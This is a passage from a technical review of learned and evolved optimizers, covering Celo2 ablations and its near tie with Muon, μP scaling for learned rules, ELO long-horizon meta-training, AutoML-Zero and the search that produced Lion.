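| 16 units per hidden layer | 3.857 |
| 32 units per hidden layer | 3.869 |
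| Extra output for the size of each change, as in the 197-parameter rule | 3.900 |
| Raw outputs, no normalization | 3.961 |
| Normalization added only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| Large outputs clipped instead of normalized | 4.084 |

A loss of 3.812 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 45 equally likely word fragments. With raw outputs, that number rises to about 53. Without task augmentation, the loss is 4.417 and the number is 83, the largest effect in the table.

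Some of these results suggest that the search contributed to the optimizer's performance. Task augmentation had the largest effect, even though it changes only the tasks used in meta-training and not the rule's structure. Normalization lowered the loss only when it was present during meta-training. Adding it afterwards made results slightly worse, so the 313 numbers must have adapted to it.

In other rows, human design worked better than giving the search more freedom. The learned rule transferred slightly less well when it had two or four times as many hidden units, and also when it learned the size of each change.

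### The near tie with Muon

The most informative comparison was on the 124-million-weight model. The team used a version of Muon that also normalizes its update and then multiplies it by 0.2, and they gave one version of Celo2 the same multiplier. The only remaining difference was that Muon orthogonalizes a running average of the gradient, while Celo2 orthogonalizes the output of its learned network. Both use Adam for the embedding table.

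Celo2 finished with a validation loss of 3.35588 and Muon with 3.35636. The difference of 0.00048, or about 0.05% in perplexity, is small enough that another random seed could plausibly reverse it. Without the multiplier, Celo2 finished at 3.36785, slightly behind Muon. Muon was tuned over ten learning rates and each version of Celo2 over seven. Both versions of Celo2 were ahead for most of the run, so the learned network may have sped up the early and middle stages, but by the end it did about as well as a running average.

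At 1.3 billion weights the hand-designed rule did better. Huang and colleagues found that Muon reached the lowest loss there, ahead of Celo2.

### What the 4.5 hours leave out

The 4.5 GPU-hours cover one meta-training run of a finished design. The published comparisons include 14 versions of Celo2-base that would each have needed a separate run, or about 63 GPU-hours in total if they all took equally long. Someone also had to choose the outer loop's settings, such as the outer learning rate, which differs between Celo2 and Celo2-base in the training commands from Moudgil and colleagues.

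Testing the versions took much more computation than training them. At six operations per weight per token, one run of the 30-million-weight model takes over 100 times as many operations as Celo2's entire meta-training.

| Work | Approximate operations |
|---|---|
| Meta-training Celo2 once | $9 \times 10^{14}$ |
| One run of the 30-million-weight model | $1.1 \times 10^{17}$ |
| 15 versions tested at 7 learning rates each | $1.1 \times 10^{19}$ |
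| One run of the 1.3-billion-weight model | $1.0 \times 10^{20}$ |
| All 21 combinations of learning rate and weight decay at 1.3 billion | $2.1 \times 10^{21}$ |

The last row assumes that the team tried every combination at the largest size, which they may not have done. A user who switches from AdamW would have to run a similar sweep anyway, so it isn't extra compute required by Celo2.

Training on tiny images set Celo2's 313 parameters, but its designers chose the hidden size, the form of the update and the span of the squared-gradient average by their results on a language model. Celo2's score on the 30-million-weight model therefore only partly measures transfer. The games and the vision Transformer are cleaner tests of it, and the largest language model is too, to a lesser degree.

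The 4.5 hours don't include the work of developing the parts this optimizer inherited, just as we don't count the work of inventing Adam when we train a model with it. The 28 inputs come from years of work at Google on learned optimizers, which borrowed from Adam and Adafactor. Orthogonalization comes from Muon, and the schedule and weight decay are standard practice.

### Search or design

The network's 313 numbers began as random values, and nobody specified which inputs it should rely on or how it should combine them. After a few hours of training on blurry pictures, it produced update directions that suit language models and game-playing agents. Celo2-base is the best evidence here that search can produce a reusable component from such unpromising training material, because it was stable on the 124-million-weight model without orthogonalization or AdamW.

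But the search had an easy target, because the space that the outer loop explored already contained good hand-designed optimizers that were simple to express. One of the inputs that Huang and colleagues list for the 197-parameter rule is essentially Adam's update. A network with 8 units per layer can pass an input through unchanged by using two units in each layer. Celo2-base would be Adam with a normalized step if it did this with the Adam-like input, and Celo2 would be very nearly Muon if it did this with a plain running average.

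The retest by Huang and colleagues also shows that the same practice tasks produce a much weaker optimizer without the newer design. They meta-trained a larger relative of the 197-parameter rule, which has no output normalization or orthogonalization, on the four picture tasks with task augmentation. They then tuned its learning rate on each new problem, as they did for Celo2. It reached 32.1% on the vision Transformer, compared with 75.9% for Celo2, and 65.3% on ResNet-50, compared with 75.8%.

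Human design therefore seems to explain most of the transfer to larger models and longer runs. The learned step size and the learned tracking of training progress had failed to transfer, so the designers left both to the user and a hand-written schedule. Search determined the direction of each step, though it relied heavily on the network's inputs. Replacing the learned network with its Adam-style input, keeping everything else, and retuning the learning rate would measure search's contribution directly. The Muon comparison is close to this test, with the plain running average as the replacement, and there the learned network improved the final loss by 0.0005.

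## Transfer to wider networks and longer training runs

Celo2 works on large models partly because its user chooses a new learning rate for each one. Other researchers have tried to avoid this retuning by working out how updates should shrink as a network gets wider and building that scaling into the learned rule. Width had been a problem for years; Almeida, Winter and colleagues (2021) wrote in *A Generalizable Approach to Learning Optimizers* that even the newest learned optimizers struggled with slightly wider networks on the same task. Long training runs cause a separate problem because meta-training mostly uses short ones.

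### One layer at two widths

The width of a hidden layer is its number of units. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its own weights and adds the results. Suppose the previous layer has $n$ units with outputs of about 1, and the weights start at random with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the sum also starts at about 1, whatever $n$ is.

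The weight changes from a training step cancel much less, because the optimizer computes them from the same inputs that the unit receives. If the changes line up perfectly, the total moves by $n$ times the change in each weight, as in the Celo2 example.

| | Width 128 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical starting weight | 0.088 | 0.011 |
| Typical starting total | 1 | 1 |
| Change to each weight | 0.001 | 0.001 |
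| Resulting change in the total | 0.128 | 8.192 |
| Change to each weight, scaled by 1/width | 0.001 | 0.0000156 |
| Resulting change in the total | 0.128 | 0.128 |

The unscaled step changes the total by 13% of its starting size in the narrow layer but by eight times its starting size in the wide layer, where the next layer then receives inputs far outside the normal range. Dividing the wide layer's step by 64, the ratio of the two widths, brings the change back to 13%.

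### The maximal update parametrization

The maximal update parametrization, or μP, is a set of scaling rules for every layer of a network. It aims to make updates as large as possible without making a layer's outputs grow with width. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) worked out the rules for Adam and tested them on large models.

As a network widens, different layers need different learning-rate adjustments, because a hidden layer gets more inputs while the first layer of an image classifier still gets the same number of pixels. Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would protect the hidden layers but leave the first layer almost untrained.

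The rules also depend on the optimizer. With μP's starting weights, the gradient of a hidden weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and so do the steps of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, which cancels the shrinkage, so its learning rate has to shrink instead. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) therefore writes the learning rate as $\eta \times n^{-c}$, where $c$ is 0 for plain gradient descent and 1 for Adam.

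Yang and colleagues trained a simple image classifier with SGD at widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted about tenfold across these widths with the usual parametrization but hardly moved with μP. They then tuned Adam on a language model with 40 million weights and copied the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's published settings. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the final run. Some of the gain may come from differences in attention and numerical precision between the two large models.

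### Scaling a learned rule

Thérien and colleagues derived the same kind of scaling for learned optimizers. The 197-parameter rule normalizes its inputs in the same way as Celo2, except for those that encode time, which don't depend on width. The inputs therefore have the same typical size in any network, and so do the rule's outputs. Like Adam, the rule takes steps that don't shrink with width. The remedy is to divide its update by $n$ in the hidden layers:

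$$\Delta w = -\frac{1}{n}\; 0.01\; d\; e^{\,0.001\, m}$$

Here $d$ and $m$ are the rule's two outputs, as before. Thérien and colleagues also raised the first constant from 0.001 to 0.01, which worked better in meta-training. The full set of rules depends on the layer, and $n$ is the number of inputs to each unit.

| Layer | Typical starting weight | Factor applied to the layer's output | Learned update |
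|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 1 | Unchanged |
| Hidden | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 1 | Divided by $n$ |
| Output | 1 | $1/n$ | Unchanged |

In the experiments, the team initialized the output layer to zero, a common choice with μP. VeLO's design multiplies each update by the size of the tensor's weights, so a tensor that started at zero would never have changed, and the team had to remove that multiplication.

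### Tests on wider networks

Thérien and colleagues used μP to meta-train the small rule and VeLO's design on fully connected networks that classify ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The networks had three layers, were 128, 512 or 1,024 units wide, and trained for at most 1,000 steps. Meta-training on one A6000 GPU took 103 hours for the small rule and 250 hours for VeLO's design. The team calls the resulting optimizers μLO and μVeLO. They also meta-trained both designs without μP, on the same tasks and with the same compute.

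Without μP, the small learned optimizer diverged at widths above 2,048 on the images used to train it. On 64-by-64 images it diverged at a width of 512, even though it had been trained at that width. With μP, the final training loss kept improving as width increased, up to the largest widths tested, which reached 8,192 units for some of the fully connected networks. In a separate test on residual networks 2,048 units wide, the loss on held-out images was 3.83 with μP and 4.59 without it. The search was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from μP's scaling rules, which people derived.

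The hand-designed baselines were AdamW and Adam with μP, both tuned thoroughly for each task at a width of 1,024. The table gives each optimizer's average rank by training loss on five tasks, at the largest width and after 5,000 steps.

| Optimizer | Average rank out of six |
|---|---|
| μLO | 1.6 |
| μVeLO | 2.0 |
| Adam with μP | 2.6 |
| AdamW | 3.8 |
| Small learned rule without μP | 5.2 |
| VeLO's design without μP | 5.8 |

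AdamW was at a disadvantage because the team lacked the compute to retune it at every width. Adam with μP is a fairer comparison because it has the same correction for width as μLO. μLO's lead over it suggests that the search found something useful beyond that correction. But three of the five tasks used fully connected image classifiers much like the practice networks. On the other two, a vision Transformer and a language model, μLO only roughly matched the best hand-designed optimizer.

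μLO also beat the original VeLO on image classifiers 8,192 units wide, although VeLO's meta-training had used about 28,000 times as many chip-hours. VeLO did better on a language model 3,072 units wide, a kind of task that it had practised and μLO had not.

A version of μLO meta-trained only at a width of 128 fell behind the three-width version as networks got wider. If the scaling worked perfectly, one width would have been enough. But the single-width version had only 8 hours of meta-training, so the lack of variety in width may not be the whole reason it fell behind.

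### Deeper networks and longer runs

The theory behind μP, as Thérien and colleagues used it, covers only width. But they also tested their optimizers on networks with 16 layers, about five times as deep as the practice networks, and on runs of 25,000 steps, 25 times as long as the practice runs. All these networks were 1,024 units wide, so width was not a difficulty.

Both optimizers with μP stayed stable in every test. Without it, the small rule diverged immediately on the deep image classifier, and VeLO's design diverged on the deep vision Transformer and language model. In the long runs, the better of the two optimizers without μP made no progress on the image classifier, became unstable on the vision Transformer, and diverged on the language model after 8,000 steps.

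Thérien and colleagues suspect that μP helps by keeping the network's activations stable. Without it, the outputs of the first layer grew quickly in deep networks, and the final outputs changed abruptly about 13,000 steps into a long run. They note that these changes could be a result of the failure rather than its cause. The gains on deeper networks and longer runs were measured in experiments, but nobody has derived them from the theory, and they may not hold at much greater depths or lengths.

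*PyLO* reports that adding a hand-written learning-rate schedule and weight decay to learned optimizers after meta-training sometimes improved them substantially.

### Does the theory hold after the first steps?

The derivation assumes that updates stay aligned with a layer's inputs throughout training, as in the table of two widths. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) measured this alignment while training language models with AdamW and found that it lasts only briefly. Afterwards, changing the weights by a given percentage changes a layer's output by about the same percentage in narrow and wide networks. Dividing the step by width then makes a wide network's updates too small.

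Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates still transferred well when they strengthened weight decay by the same factor that μP used to shrink the steps. Weight decay shrinks the weights, so a small step changes them proportionally more. They conclude that μP acts mainly as an extra warm-up. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites research showing that transfer with μP works mostly early in training unless weight decay is adjusted.

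The alignment can fail when batches are large compared with the width of the network. Thérien and colleagues used batches of 4,096 images for networks 128 to 8,192 units wide, so it may have failed in their tests too. μP explains well why μLO works for the first few hundred steps in a wide network, but μLO's success over thousands of steps probably also depends on something else. One candidate is an effect that Kosson and colleagues describe in training without weight decay, where the weights grow until the relative size of the updates no longer depends on the peak learning rate.

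### How errors build up over a long run

Huang and colleagues approached training length directly. They describe the weights after $m$ steps as the ideal weights plus the lasting effects of every earlier mistake:

$$w_m - w_m^* \approx \sum_{n=0}^{m-1} C_{n,m}\,\epsilon_n$$

Here $\epsilon_n$ is the error in the update at step $n$, and $C_{n,m}$ is how much later steps have magnified or reduced it. To see why short runs can hide a problem, suppose every step adds an error of size 1 in the same direction and multiplies all earlier errors by a constant.

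| Constant | Total error after 1,000 steps | Total error after 19,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 1.001 | 1,717 | about $1.8 \times 10^{11}$ |

The totals differ by less than a factor of three after 1,000 steps, but after 19,000 steps one has levelled off and the other has ruined the run. An outer loop that scores only short runs would therefore give the first rule little advantage over the second.

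Most meta-training also restarts every practice run from random weights, so it keeps repeating the early steps. With the run lengths used for Celo2, 58% of practice steps fall within the first 500 steps of a run, 16% come after step 1,000, and none come after step 2,000. Huang and colleagues later tested their rules on a language-model run of 19,074 steps.

Making the practice runs longer also causes problems, because a half-trained rule often diverges late in a run and produces enormous outer gradients. These distort the outer optimizer's running averages and can spoil its later updates even after the rule has recovered.

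### ELO

Huang and colleagues' method, ELO ("efficient long-horizon" learning), changes how the outer loop trains a rule but not the rule's architecture. They applied it to Celo2 and to a simpler rule, a version of the 197-parameter one enlarged to about 2,400 parameters.

The first component is the resume buffer. After each practice run, the program finds the step with the lowest loss, just before training stalled or diverged, and saves the complete state at that point. The next run starts from the saved state with probability 0.8 and from fresh random weights otherwise. Each fresh start therefore begins a chain that averages five runs, each continuing from the best point of the one before. The furthest step reached in meta-training was 5,153 with a resume probability of 0.1 and 91,221 with 0.9. The saved state includes the running totals that PES needs, so resuming a run adds no bias to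 the outer gradient.

On its own, the buffer made meta-training unstable, because it sent the rule into difficult late stages before it could handle them. The second component is guidance from an expert, a hand-designed optimizer. At every inner step, the expert and the learned rule each propose new weights, and the program mixes them:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-a)\,w_{t+1}^{\text{expert}} + a\,w_{t+1}^{\text{learned}}$$

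The number $a$ rises steadily from 0 at the start of meta-training to 1 at the end. The meta-loss changes in the same proportion:

$$(1-a)\Big[\,0.7\,(1-\cos\theta) + 0.3\,\big|\,\lVert\Delta^{\text{expert}}\rVert - \lVert\Delta^{\text{learned}}\rVert\,\big|\,\Big] + a\,\ell$$

The part in square brackets measures imitation by comparing the sizes of the two updates and the angle $\theta$ between them. The last term is the ordinary training loss $\ell$. Early in meta-training, the expert's updates produce nearly all the progress, so the training loss carries almost no information about the learned rule, and the rule learns by copying the expert. By the end, the rule learns only from the training loss.

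Meta-training Celo2 with ELO took 6 hours and 25 minutes on one H100 GPU, 24% longer than without ELO. The simpler rule took 4 hours and 23 minutes. The search for good settings took much longer. Huang and colleagues tried nine resume probabilities and nine weightings of direction against size, mostly on the simpler rule. These runs would have taken about 79 GPU-hours in total if all of them had gone to full length.

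### ELO against AdamW and Muon

Huang and colleagues tested the ELO-trained rules in the same ImageNet comparison as Celo2. The table gives the validation accuracy for each optimizer.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Simpler learned rule | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Simpler learned rule with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

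ELO fixed the simpler rule's failure on long runs but improved Celo2, which already handled them well, by only about half a percentage point. The team did not run Muon on these image tasks.

Celo2 with ELO reached a lower validation loss than all the other optimizers, including Muon, on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. At 1.3 billion weights, it still beat AdamW and ordinary Celo2, but Muon did best.

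The learned rules lost to Muon on the largest model because of its size. Training length can't explain the result, because that model trained for 19,274 steps, almost exactly as many as the 124-million-weight model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed optimizers do, and suggest combining ELO with μP.

ELO's wins over Muon are also weaker evidence of transfer than they seem, because Huang and colleagues used both models on which it won to make design choices. They chose the expert by its results on the 30-million-weight model. They chose a resume probability of 0.8 because it worked well on the 124-million-weight model, even though 0.1 had given the best results on small ImageNet images. Muon won on the 1.3-billion-weight model, which they had not used for these choices.

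### What the expert contributes

Adam was the best expert for the simpler rule, and Muon was the best for Celo2. Huang and colleagues think the simpler rule can't easily copy Muon because it treats each weight separately, while Muon works on whole matrices. They think Muon suits Celo2 because Celo2 already contains Muon's main operation.

The simpler rule, which had Adam as its teacher, finished close to AdamW, slightly above it on the vision Transformer and slightly below it on ResNet-50. Much of its improvement may therefore come from learning to behave like Adam. On the 30-million-weight language model, expert guidance improved results substantially even without the buffer. Adding the buffer improved them further, and this extra gain grew late in training, as one would expect if practice on later steps helped. Comparing the simpler rule with one meta-trained only to imitate Adam would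 show how much the search added beyond imitation.

ELO shows that a search can start from a human solution and improve on it, at least on the smaller language models. Because it imitates an expert, it is a poor model of evolution, which had no working learner to copy and had to find one from scratch. The imitation matters less for Celo2, which had learned a usable rule without any expert.

### A rule that recombines old gradients

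The design of the October 2026 optimizer from Choi and colleagues lets it handle long runs. It stores the latest gradient and averages over successive earlier stretches of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, which together cover 63 steps. Because each stretch is twice as long as the last, 17 stored averages cover 131,071 steps. A 37,389-parameter network combines the averages in shares that add up to 1, then multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 2. Every update is therefore a scaled average of gradients from the run itself, which limits how far a bad prediction can move the weights.

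Meta-training used four small image and data classifiers with 2,142 to 8,450 weights each. It took 64 outer steps and 0.87 hours on an Nvidia B200 GPU. The team backpropagated through 20-step segments, as Andrychowicz and colleagues did in 2016. Meta-training needed a few thousand inner steps, compared with 80 million for Celo2.

The rule was tested on two small language models, BERT-Tiny for 100,000 steps and GPT-Tiny for 50,000. The table shows the final validation loss when the rule trained different parts of each model and Adam trained the rest.

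| Parts trained by the learned rule | BERT-Tiny | GPT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| None (Adam trains everything) | 3.81 | 4.27 |
| Everything | 3.89 | 4.30 |
| Everything except the input and output layers | 3.46 | 4.25 |
| Only the input and output layers | 3.48 | 4.31 |

The learned rule did slightly worse than Adam when it trained the whole model. On BERT-Tiny, both ways of dividing the work between the two beat either optimizer alone, so the benefit seems to come from combining them. The long memory also mattered there. With only 63 steps of history, the third arrangement gave a loss of 3.82, no better than Adam's.

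All the baselines used default settings, with no tuning, learning-rate schedule or weight decay, because Choi and colleagues wanted to compare optimizers as people might use them straight away. Tuning Adam could easily erase the learned rule's lead of 0.02 on GPT-Tiny. On a vision Transformer, the learned rule reached a test accuracy of 31.7%, well above Adam's 28.0% but barely above the 31.2% of SGD with momentum.

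The rule also stored more than eight times as much data as Adam on the language models, and each GPT-Tiny step took 2.3 times as long when the rule trained the whole model. It stayed stable for more than 600 times the length of its practice runs, which is strong evidence of transfer to longer training. But both language models were 128 units wide, so the tests don't show whether the rule would work on wide networks.

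## Unsupervised rules and evolved programs

All the learned optimizers described so far start from the gradient, and the outer loop only has to find a good way to use it. The table lists three searches that had to find more, ordered by how much of the algorithm people supplied.

| System | What people supplied | What the search had to find | Where the search started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion (2023) | Network, loss, gradient, learning-rate schedule | The update formula | AdamW |
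| Unsupervised rule (2018) | Network, general layout of a backward pass | An update rule that needs no labels or loss | An untrained rule |
| AutoML-Zero (2020) | Data, 65 mathematical operations, a loop that feeds in examples | The model, its starting weights and the way it learns | Empty programs |

VeLO and Celo2 belong in the same category as Lion, but their outer loops started from random values, while Lion's started from a working optimizer.

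### A rule that learns without labels

In unsupervised learning, people train a network on unlabeled data, hoping that its outputs will be useful for a later task. Human-designed methods give the network a substitute goal, such as compressing each picture and rebuilding it. In *Meta-Learning Update Rules for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) trained a variational autoencoder, a standard network of this kind, on small photographs. Late in training, its outputs became much less useful for classifying the photographs, even though its own loss kept improving.

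An outer loop found an update rule that has no substitute goal. Without a loss, the rule has no gradient to follow, so it has to produce its own learning signals. Every unit of the target network gets a copy of the same small network, which takes in the unit's activity and a signal from the layer above. The small network outputs 64 numbers, which determine the signal for the layer below. The change to a weight depends mostly on the numbers for the two units it connects.

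Researchers designed much of this. The signals travel backwards layer by layer, as in backpropagation, but through a separate set of weights. They also wrote ten kinds of weight change, four of which keep units from becoming copies of each other, and the outer loop learned how to mix them.

Labels enter only in the outer loop. To score the rule, the program takes the target network's outputs $x_a$ for a small labelled batch and fits a linear formula $\hat v$ that predicts the labels $y_a$. It then tests that formula on a second batch, $b$:

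$$\hat v = \arg\min_v \Big(\lVert y_a - v^{\top}x_a\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert v\rVert^2\Big), \qquad \text{meta-loss} = \text{CosDist}\big(y_b,\; \hat v^{\top}x_b\big)$$

The $\lambda$ term discourages large coefficients, and CosDist measures the angle between the true labels and the predicted ones. The outer loop adds up this score over the run and backpropagates through short segments of it. The finished rule can train a network without labels.

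The practice tasks used photographs or images of printed letters, at most 16 by 16 pixels, and networks with 2 to 5 layers of 64 to 512 units. The program shuffled the pixel positions for each task so that the rule could not rely on which pixels were neighbours. Meta-training took about eight days on 512 CPU workers, or roughly 100,000 worker-hours.

The rule transferred well to new images. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, with ten labelled examples per class, its outputs gave better accuracy than the autoencoder's and than ordinary training on the labelled examples alone. The rule could train networks with up to 11 layers or 10,000 units per layer. It also worked with new activation functions, on which the 2016 rule of Andrychowicz and colleagues had failed. One of these was a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere and so provides no useful gradient for gradient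 descent. With it, the learned rule still reached twice the accuracy of an untrained network.

The rule transferred much less well from images to text. Metz and colleagues tested it on classifying film reviews, represented by counts of 1,000 words, as positive or negative. After 30 hours of meta-training, the rule improved on an untrained network by almost 10%, although accuracy was still low. After 200 hours it did poorly on the reviews, even though it was still improving on new sets of images. The longer meta-training had made the rule more specialized, which the team could see only because they tested it on text.

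Later work in this line has stayed small in scale. In *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026) replaced the small network with readable formulas built from products of nearby activities and weights. They meta-trained the formulas on a single row of pixels from the digits 0 to 4 and tested them on the digits 5 to 9, with 16 units in each hidden layer. Networks trained with the formulas reached 67% accuracy, compared with 71% for backpropagation and 68% when the first layer was fixed with principal component analysis and the rest trained with backpropagation.

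### Evolving whole algorithms

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed the network as well. It searched for complete programs with three parts: "Setup" prepares the program's memory, "Predict" turns an input into an answer, and "Learn" changes the memory after the program gets the correct label. Each line applies one operation, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The team chose 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school and deliberately left out derivatives.

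To score a program, the computer runs Predict and Learn on each training example in turn, then runs only Predict on examples the program hasn't met. The search itself works by mutation and selection:

1. Start with a population of about 100 empty programs on each processor.
2. Remove the oldest program.
3. Pick ten programs at random and copy the most accurate one.
4. Usually, mutate the copy by inserting or deleting a line, rewriting one of the three parts at random, or changing one detail of a line.
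5. Add the copy to the population and return to step 2.

The processors also exchange programs from time to time, so a good one can spread.

Working programs are extremely rare in this space. The team generated programs at random for a very easy problem, fitting a linear relationship. Even with a limited choice of operations and a fixed program length, only one in 10 million beat a hand-designed solution. For other simple problems, the figure could be one in a trillion. In *AutoML-Zero*, a blog post about the work, Real and Liang (2020) report that evolution could be tens of thousands of times faster than random search because it can build on partial successes.

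Each main experiment used 10,000 CPU cores for five days, or 1.2 million core-hours. A core could process 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second, partly by recognizing duplicates and stopping bad programs early. At that speed, one experiment would cover 9 to 43 trillion programs, although the slower tasks probably kept the actual number lower.

### What evolution rediscovered

The clearest rediscovery of backpropagation came from an easier experiment. Real and colleagues generated data with small two-layer "teacher" networks, and limited the evolved programs to a fixed number of lines and only the operations that such a network needs. With a single teacher, the evolved program contained the teacher's weights as constants and learned nothing. With many teachers, such as 100, no fixed set of weights could work, and evolution produced code that learns the weights from the data.

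In ordinary notation, the evolved program predicts $\hat y = v \cdot \max(0, Mx)$, where $M$ and $v$ are the weights of its two layers. After each example it makes these changes:

$$\delta = \eta\,(y-\hat y), \qquad M \leftarrow M + \delta\,(v\odot h)\,x^{\top}, \qquad v \leftarrow v + \delta\, h$$

Here $\eta$ is a learning rate, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $h$ has a 1 for each active hidden unit and a 0 for the others. The change to $M$ is exactly what backpropagation gives for a squared error, but the change to $v$ is approximate because the program uses 1 where the exact version would use each active unit's output.

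The main experiments let program length vary and allowed nearly all the operations. Each task was to distinguish two classes of small images, with each image reduced to between 8 and 256 numbers. Evolution first produced a flawed form of gradient descent and later a correct one. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program beat a hand-designed two-layer network.

The best program uses one weight matrix $W$ and computes $a^{\top}Wb$, where $a$ and $b$ are two noisy copies of the image. It rescales each gradient to length one and makes its final predictions with the sum of all the weight matrices it had during training. Researchers had already used each of these techniques, and Real and Liang acknowledge that the search had not yet produced a fundamentally new algorithm.

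The team then tested the program on full-size images of 3,072 numbers each, still with two classes at a time. They gave the hand-designed baselines as much compute for tuning as they had spent finding and tuning the evolved program.

| Images | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 84.1% | 82.2% | 77.7% |
| House numbers | 88.1% | 85.1% | 59.6% |
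| Shrunken ImageNet | 80.8% | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| Clothes | 98.6% | 98.2% | 97.9% |

The comparison was fair to the baselines, and the search hadn't used three of the four datasets. But a two-layer network is a weak baseline for image classification. Modern image models rely on convolution and batch normalization, which the program's language couldn't express.

The team also had to retune every constant in the program for it to work on larger images. Retuning couldn't fix some other evolved programs, which calculated their learning rate from an unrelated quantity, such as the length of a vector, that happened to have a good value on the practice tasks. On larger inputs the value was wrong and accuracy could collapse, so people had to find the line responsible and replace it with a constant they could tune. Celo's learned step sizes had failed on large networks in a similar way.

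The length of training also affected which programs evolved. In a further experiment, the team started evolution from the two-layer network and limited each program to 10 passes through its training data. All 30 repeats evolved a learning rate that falls during training. With 100 passes, only 3 of 30 did.

### How the search found Lion

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang et al., 2023), which shares three authors with AutoML-Zero, describes a much narrower search that kept the network, loss and gradient fixed and evolved only the update rule. A candidate program receives the weights, the gradient and the scheduled learning rate, and can store two numbers per weight between steps, as AdamW does. It can use any of 45 mathematical functions.

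Good update rules are rare even in this smaller space. The team tried more than 2 million random programs on a practice task, and the best was still much worse than AdamW. So they filled the starting population with 1,000 copies of AdamW. Evolution from there beat a search that had four times the compute but could change only AdamW's constants, which suggests that changing the formula helped, at least on the practice tasks.

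Each search ran on 100 TPU v2 chips for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Most did the same thing as another program despite being written differently, so only 20,000 to 30,000 needed testing. Each test took up to 20 minutes on one chip. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) cites this number of programs as evidence that symbolic search is inefficient even when it starts from human-designed optimizers.

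The team ran five searches, then another round starting from the best program found, for a total of about 3,000 TPU-days. That is about 100 TPU-months, or one-fortieth of VeLO's chip time. The whole project probably used more compute, because Chen and colleagues also analysed 50 search runs to study overfitting. Fifty runs of the standard size would take about 15,000 TPU-days.

Overfitting was the main obstacle to transfer. As a search went on, its programs kept improving on the practice tasks but eventually began to get worse on a task about 500 times larger. This happened 15% of the way through one search and 90% of the way through another. The searches that overfitted later tended to produce programs that transferred better.

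Chen and colleagues dealt with this by selecting programs in stages. Programs that did well in the search moved on to a task ten times larger, and only those that beat the baseline there moved on to one a hundred times larger. The final uses could be more than 10,000 times larger than the practice tasks. Unlike in VeLO's meta-training, performance on the larger tasks formally determined which rule survived. Lion's success on models of moderate size therefore partly results from selection on larger models.

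### The formula

The surviving program still contained several useless steps, including an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine. People removed these, and what remained was Lion, short for "evolved sign momentum":

$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\,\big[\operatorname{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\, w_t\big]$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t$$

The rule keeps one running average of the gradient, $m$, which covers roughly the last 100 steps at the default $\beta_2 = 0.99$. It mixes that average with the current gradient and uses only the sign of the result, so apart from weight decay, every weight moves up or down by exactly the learning rate $\eta_t$. At the default $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the average counts nine times as much as the current gradient in the mix. A single gradient can therefore reverse a weight's direction only if it points the other way and is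 more than nine times as large as the average.

The simplification changed the rule slightly. The evolved program had constants of 0.899 and 1.109 and updated its stored average $v$ in two stages:

$$c = 0.101\,g + 0.899\,v, \qquad v \leftarrow -0.109\,g + 1.109\,c \approx 0.003\,g + 0.997\,v$$

This average covers roughly the last 330 steps. Rounding the constants to 0.9 and 1.1 gives the published value of 0.99, which shortens the average to less than a third of that length.

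Lion stores one number per weight where AdamW stores two, so it needs less memory. It usually needs a smaller learning rate than AdamW, with stronger weight decay to compensate. The user has to choose both, along with the learning rate schedule, much as with Celo2. The hand-designed optimizer most similar to Lion is signSGD with momentum, which also keeps only the sign of an averaged gradient. Lion's main addition is to use two different averages, one to compute the step and one to track past gradients.

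### Lion on large models

Chen and colleagues compared Lion with AdamW, or with Adafactor where memory was short, and tuned each optimizer for each task.

| Test | Lion | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer on ImageNet, 87 million weights | 77.44% | 75.48% (AdamW) |
| The same, with strong data augmentation | 80.77% | 80.12% (AdamW) |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 76.45% | 76.34% (AdamW) |
| Language model, 7.5 billion weights, 21 understanding tasks | 61.7 | 61.3 (Adafactor) |
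| The same model, 3 text-generation tasks | 24.7 | 24.1 (Adafactor) |

Lion's largest gains were on image models. On a very large private photo collection, a vision Transformer trained with Lion matched one twice its size trained with AdamW, using a third of the compute. An image generator trained with Lion reached AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps.

In language modeling, Lion reached AdamW's loss up to twice as fast on two smaller text collections. On a much larger collection, with models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens, it matched Adafactor's perplexity throughout training and scored only slightly better on downstream tasks. Chen and colleagues also report that Lion's advantage shrinks with strong data augmentation or with batches smaller than 64.

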